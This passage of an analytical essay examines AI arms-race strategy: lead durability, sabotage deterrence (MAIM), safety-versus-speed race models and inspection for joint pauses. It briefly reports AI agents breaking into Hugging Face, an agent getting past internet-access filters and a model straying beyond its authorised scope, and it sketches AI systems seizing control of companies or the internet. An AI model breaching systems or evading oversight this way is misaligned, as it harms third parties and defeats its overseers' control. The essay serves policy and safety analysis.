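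The rival can also respond without matching the leader's AI, by building more warheads, moving them more often or putting them on alert. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, notes that stopping someone from becoming ruler usually takes less time than becoming ruler. The leader may therefore have less time to use a new weapon than the rival's lag in AI suggests. These responses are also dangerous, because a country that fears losing its nuclear weapons is more likely to launch them by mistake.

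### Which capability could be decisive

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi lists advanced drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons and decisive cyber weapons among the possible weapons. Building a drone swarm requires factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Robots that could build such weapons quickly have improved more slowly than AI models.

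A cyber weapon avoids this delay, because a leader can write and copy it within its own data centres. It would still have to work on every important system at once, including some not connected to any network. The leader could not rehearse the full attack without revealing it.

One reply is that the leader doesn't need a single superweapon if it has many modest advantages. Kokotajlo imagines rating countries' ability to win wars on the scale used for chess players, where a 400-point advantage means about a 90% chance of winning. A 40-point advantage gives only a 56% chance, but ten of them, in intelligence, planning, logistics and so on, would add up to 400 points.

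Such advantages might well decide a conventional war between otherwise equal countries. But adding them together overstates their combined effect if some of them overlap or if the armed forces adopt them at different times. Better targeting is of little use to an army without enough missiles. A 90% chance of winning is also a poor reason to attack a nuclear power, because the attacker's cities could be destroyed whether it wins or loses.

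Another reply is that the leader might not need to fight. Kokotajlo is more interested in a company taking control of the American government through lobbying, activism and deception than in one defeating it. The company's own AI systems might first take control of the company. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, by KatjaGrace (2014), he compares this to the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. A few hundred Spaniards defeated empires of millions, largely because the empires' local enemies joined them. European diseases also killed much of the population, so the conquests don't show how far strategy and better weapons alone could have gone.

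Christiano was more sceptical in the same discussion. He argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and that a government could seize a company that grew too powerful. AI companies are much larger now, but even Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. Christiano agreed that a very fast and surprising jump in ability could be decisive, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

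### Whether the lead would last long enough

Abiri identifies a "durable lead assumption" behind the case for racing, the belief that a burst of speed can create a lasting lead. Its supporters argue that followers can't afford the data centres, that export controls keep the best chips from them, and that customers won't replace models already built into their software. Abiri replies that costs fall too fast for a lead to last. The price of running a model of a given ability fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. He also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had reduced innovation at the affected firms.

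Falling costs also help the leader advance. American developers have stayed ahead of Chinese ones since 2023, even though each advantage lasted only months. A leader could therefore stay ahead for years yet have at most seven months to exploit any one capability.

Bostrom's argument, however, doesn't require a durable lead. If a leader could disarm its rivals in three months, it would not matter that they would otherwise have caught up in seven. Abiri's evidence is a stronger objection to the idea that a leader could come to dominate by gradually accumulating modest advantages, since its rivals would acquire the same ones a few months later.

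Theft could end the lead even sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, of which only the highest can stop a determined operation by a well-equipped state. People generally put the leading AI companies at level two or three, and moving up to four or five would take more than a few months.

Even a successful takeoff might leave no human leader in control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the rapid progress most likely to create a huge gap also gives people the least time to make the AI safe. If the AI stops following instructions, the country that built it can't use it to gain an advantage.

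### Sabotage before the lead matures

A rival that expects to lose everything has a strong reason to act early. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed basing deterrence on the threat of such action. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to build superintelligence, others would disrupt the project by covert sabotage or open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. The expectation of these attacks would deter every state from trying.

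The threat could be effective without destroying the project. In Bostrom's example, sabotage that delayed the leader by six months would erase its lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such deterrence could last. Sabotage can damage a data centre but doesn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms or engineers from designing better chips. Eventually a project might reach the same level of capability with smaller, more scattered sites that are harder to find. The developers would also improve their defences, perhaps with AI that repairs its own software flaws. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, a state would have only missiles left, and it might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there.

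Everyone also has to understand the threat in advance. A government that doesn't believe superintelligence is near may ignore the warning, then treat the sabotage as an unprovoked attack. AI progress is harder to see from outside than the missiles each side could count in the nuclear standoff, because companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Gradual progress also offers no obvious moment to strike.

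Past sabotage has had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. A similar setback might matter more in AI, where the entire lead could be a few months, but the saboteur would have to repeat the attack for as long as the leader kept trying.

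Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence altogether, because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war and they cannot tell which is more dangerous. They think a delay might be worthwhile if it gave governments time to negotiate and researchers time to make AI safer. For a would-be leader, the possibility of sabotage means that rivals may act against it while it is still technically ahead.

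### When a lead could be decisive

The timing can be put as a simple condition. Let *b* be the months a leader needs to build a decisive weapon and *u* the months it needs to use it. Let *W* be the months until a rival can match or block the weapon, and *D* the months until a rival discovers the plan and acts. The leader succeeds only if

*b* + *u* < *W* and *b* + *u* < *D*

Suppose *W* is seven months. A cyber weapon that took two months to build and one to use would meet the condition if the leader could keep it secret for those three months. A drone army that took two years to build would take far too long. The United States met neither condition for conquering the Soviet Union in the 1940s, because 49 months was too little time to build the arsenal that Harmon's committee implied it would need.

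AI would let the leader build a drone army in time only if it sped up manufacturing far more than it sped up the follower's progress. That might happen if one secret project went through most of a takeoff before its rivals began theirs. The project would need security good enough to stop state hackers, or its rivals would soon have the same model. Its weapon would have to prevent nuclear retaliation almost completely, and its owners would have to trust an untested system enough to risk their country on it.

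A company in the lead would also need a state on its side. Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project they think is close to superintelligence, so the company would have to work for its government, hide from it or control it.

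## Using a lead to slow down

A leader that can't dominate its rivals could use its lead to be careful. Suppose its newest model behaves strangely in tests. If the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader can spend three months finding out why and still release first. With a rival only three weeks behind, the leader would lose first place by taking that long, and the rival may release something just as dangerous with less testing. How much caution a lead allows therefore depends on what the follower does in response.

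### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

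Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of just under *s* − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower. The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

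(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ

which simplifies to

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

A leader that wins gets a payoff of *s*, so it wants as much safety as possible without losing. It chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result without the algebra.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity *e* = 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.3, the follower would win with a level just under 0.1, because the follower gets nothing from losing and so prefers even a small chance of success. With *e* = 0.4, the leader can choose 0.5. The follower then gets 0.3 whether it undercuts the leader (0.5 − 0.2) or concedes (0.6 × 0.5). Doubling the lead would raise the leader's safety level as much as halving the enmity.

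In both cases the leader is 0.2 safer than a follower that can just match it. The lead allows that 0.2 difference, and any further safety comes from the follower's fear of disaster.

Δ measures a lead by how much extra disaster risk the follower would have to accept to erase it, rather than in months. A lead of 0.2 means 20 percentage points of extra risk. Nobody has measured any AI developer's lead this way. Cutting corners might also save a real developer much less time than the model assumes.

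A leader with more competitors usually has a smaller lead over the nearest one. If every team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and *e* = 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. This is discouraging for American developers, who overtake each other every few weeks.

### When rivals can't see each other's progress

A leader often has to guess how far ahead it is. One might expect better information to make everyone safer, but in this model it often does the opposite. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

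| Highest possible capability | Enmity *e* | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, can't tell whether cutting corners would help them. When both teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races. When each knows only its own, a strong team can be careful and still have a good chance of winning, so the danger comes from races between two weak teams.

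Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where e is the usual mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. An advantage of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. When luck matters more, cutting corners gains less, so states generally take more care. In one example with high enmity, knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous only if *m* is above 6, where an advantage of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. Below that, the benefit of discovering that the rival is far behind outweighs the danger of discovering that it is close.

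A leader that overestimates its rival may take unnecessary risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By the time the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, it had 40 of its own. The example fits their model only loosely, since the main danger was war, not an accident during development. But estimates of China's lag in AI range from weeks to nine months, so a similar mistake is possible.

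A bigger lead doesn't always reduce the danger either. In another model of such races, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Presumably a bitter rival that can't win by being careful has less to lose by taking risks.

The leader's caution also does not protect anyone from the follower's accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when both states can cause a disaster, each takes fewer precautions because its own precautions do less to prevent a disaster.

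### Halting alone for a year

In Gan's scenario, described earlier, two countries race toward AI that surpasses human scientists, and a leader six months ahead could halt for about 12 months before the follower drew level. Gan assumes a 75% chance that the leader would cause a catastrophe if it went at full speed and had no rival. The lead, the catch-up time and this probability are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements.

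If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If the leader halts for 12 months and moves its compute from capability research to safety research, the chance falls to 29%. These figures hold only if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example by stopping its project. If the follower carries on to the same level of AI, the chance is 99% if both race and still 94% if the leader pauses.

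The timing of a slowdown matters too. Gan tests a rule that makes the leader slow down whenever its monthly risk would exceed a ceiling. The rule cuts the leader's risk from 75% to 65% but raises the total risk from 80% to 97%. It delays the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, which lets a less careful follower build equally powerful models.

### Why a joint pause needs closer monitoring over time

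If both countries pause, the leader no longer has to restart after 12 months. In Gan's scenario, a two-year joint pause cuts the chance of a catastrophe to 7% and a three-year one to about 2%, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other.

However, each country would do even better by secretly continuing while the other waited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that supporters of racing see this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They themselves reject this view, partly because racing makes rivals more likely to race and increases the danger even for the winner. Gan accepts it and works out how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive.

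Gan gives mutual restraint a value of 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. With a probability *q* of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay if

3.2(1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* ≤ 2.5

so *q* must be at least 32%. Being caught "in time" means before the secret project catches up, and that time shrinks as both countries install more chips. Inspectors therefore have to get faster:

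| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Average months inspectors can take to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 31 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 |

The averages in the last column can be longer than the catch-up times because a 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. In the example, neither country will pay for inspectors who would find a secret project in less than 18 months on average, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost would rule it out from the start. If the agreement also committed the follower to as much safety research as the leader, it could last 25.5 months.

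These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the shrinking response time doesn't. That shrinkage complicates Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to pause for five years from 2035. A fixed inspection schedule that worked in the first year might be too slow by the third. Countries with similar amounts of compute would have less time from the start. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

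Even with enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

The threat to restart may not be believable either. If governments thought a race was as dangerous as it is in Gan's scenario, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race. No amount of monitoring would then deter the rival until about six months of safety research had made a race less deadly.

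However, a leader that pauses might recover from being overtaken. In Gan's scenario, even if the follower secretly advanced throughout a three-year pause and passed the leader, the leader would still finish first after restarting because its research is much faster. The follower would benefit from cheating only if it could do something valuable with its temporary lead.

### What developers did in 2026

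Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, it changed the policy so that it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

This is close to what the race models predict, since a developer with a small lead has little room for caution. It also means that the condition for pausing may rarely hold. The median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks, which is hard to call significant. If every American developer had the same policy, possibly none would ever pause, even if all were worried about their models.

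OpenAI paused work mostly in response to failures. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it suspended part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, another agent got past the filters on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing its other training and tool-using work with its most capable models. Later that month, it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

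These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes stop even without a comfortable lead. But the pauses were short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, six or seven weeks after news that it had shelved GPT-6.1.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that a developer moving at a steadier pace might lose little time because it would avoid such interruptions. He estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. His argument is plausible, but a slower developer would have accidents too, and nobody knows how many it would avoid.

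In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the most prominent call for a slowdown, Dario Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to control it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting progress.

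Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The industry-wide limits would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. President Trump opposed slowing down, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

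By early December 2026, there was little sign that the frontier had slowed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new flagship models in November. METR had found that Anthropic was speeding up, though most of the period it measured came before Amodei's essay. METR's access to Anthropic's staff and unreleased models was much like what Amodei wanted for outside evaluators, but such access doesn't slow a developer down.

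### Does the lead limit the slowdown?

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down on their own only by as much as the American lead over China. If they slow by more, he writes in a passage Qian quotes, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead". He also thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. By his argument, a lead of six to eight months would be too short for democracies to take even one extra year without China's cooperation.

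That limit is probably too strict, because followers learn from the leader and slow down when it does. Suppose the leader in the earlier example, which was 12 points ahead, halves its speed to one point a month for two years. It ends up a year behind where it would have been, but it is still about 4.4 points ahead and could stay ahead at that speed indefinitely. The smaller lead does leave less margin for error. If the leader then had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in about six months instead of 11.

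ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a similar case with estimates for real developers. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American ones. Much of this is based on an estimate by the think tank IFP that the American advantage in compute alone should give a lead of about 13 months, half of which Chinese developers recover by distillation. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American research would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer might not reduce it at all, since Chinese developers would have to wait longer to copy them. But this would give more time only for testing, because American developers' models would keep improving at the same rate.

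Parrack thinks the lead in months is the wrong measure. He puts the American advantage in AI compute at 9 to 1, below the estimate of 16 to 1 used earlier. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and he expects this to make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. The American company could then match its rival's pace with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. This works only while China remains short of chips, and Parrack considers the possibility that export controls fail or that China pools its compute in a single project. Theft of a model's parameters could also wipe out the lead overnight, and he counts time to improve security as another benefit of slowing down.

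People also disagree about whether the extra time would be useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe one argument for racing, which is that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI down would slow their research too. Amodei grants that, for this reason, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, but he says current models have become "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. If he is right, a developer could learn a lot from the models it already has before building the next one.

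### How large a lead is large enough?

Qian objects that no lead ever seems large enough. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. When she asked how far ahead, nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

Qian thinks the obstacle to slowing down is anxiety more than capability. People who accept that Chinese models are months behind still worry about China's engineers, electricity or data. Qian replies that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use it to train models without enough advanced chips. She doesn't expect either advantage to matter much during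 a slowdown.

The counterargument is that a wider lead gives the leader more time. Amodei wants to keep the lead as large as possible to give democracies "breathing room". In Gan's scenario, slowing the follower lets the leader pause for longer. The chance of a catastrophe starts at 29%. If the leader uses all the extra time, it falls to 18% when the follower learns from the leader at half the rate, and to 24% when the follower's own research is a quarter slower.

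That is a good reason to protect models from theft and distillation, but a poor reason to race first and slow down later. In the earlier example, doubling the leader's speed added only a month to the follower's lag, and it would bring more dangerous models much sooner. The reply also doesn't answer Qian's question, since another month of lead would always be worth something. A government could answer it by deciding how many months of safety work it needs and comparing that with how long the follower would take to catch up. If it needed a year and the follower resembled the one in Gan's scenario, a six-month lead would already be enough.
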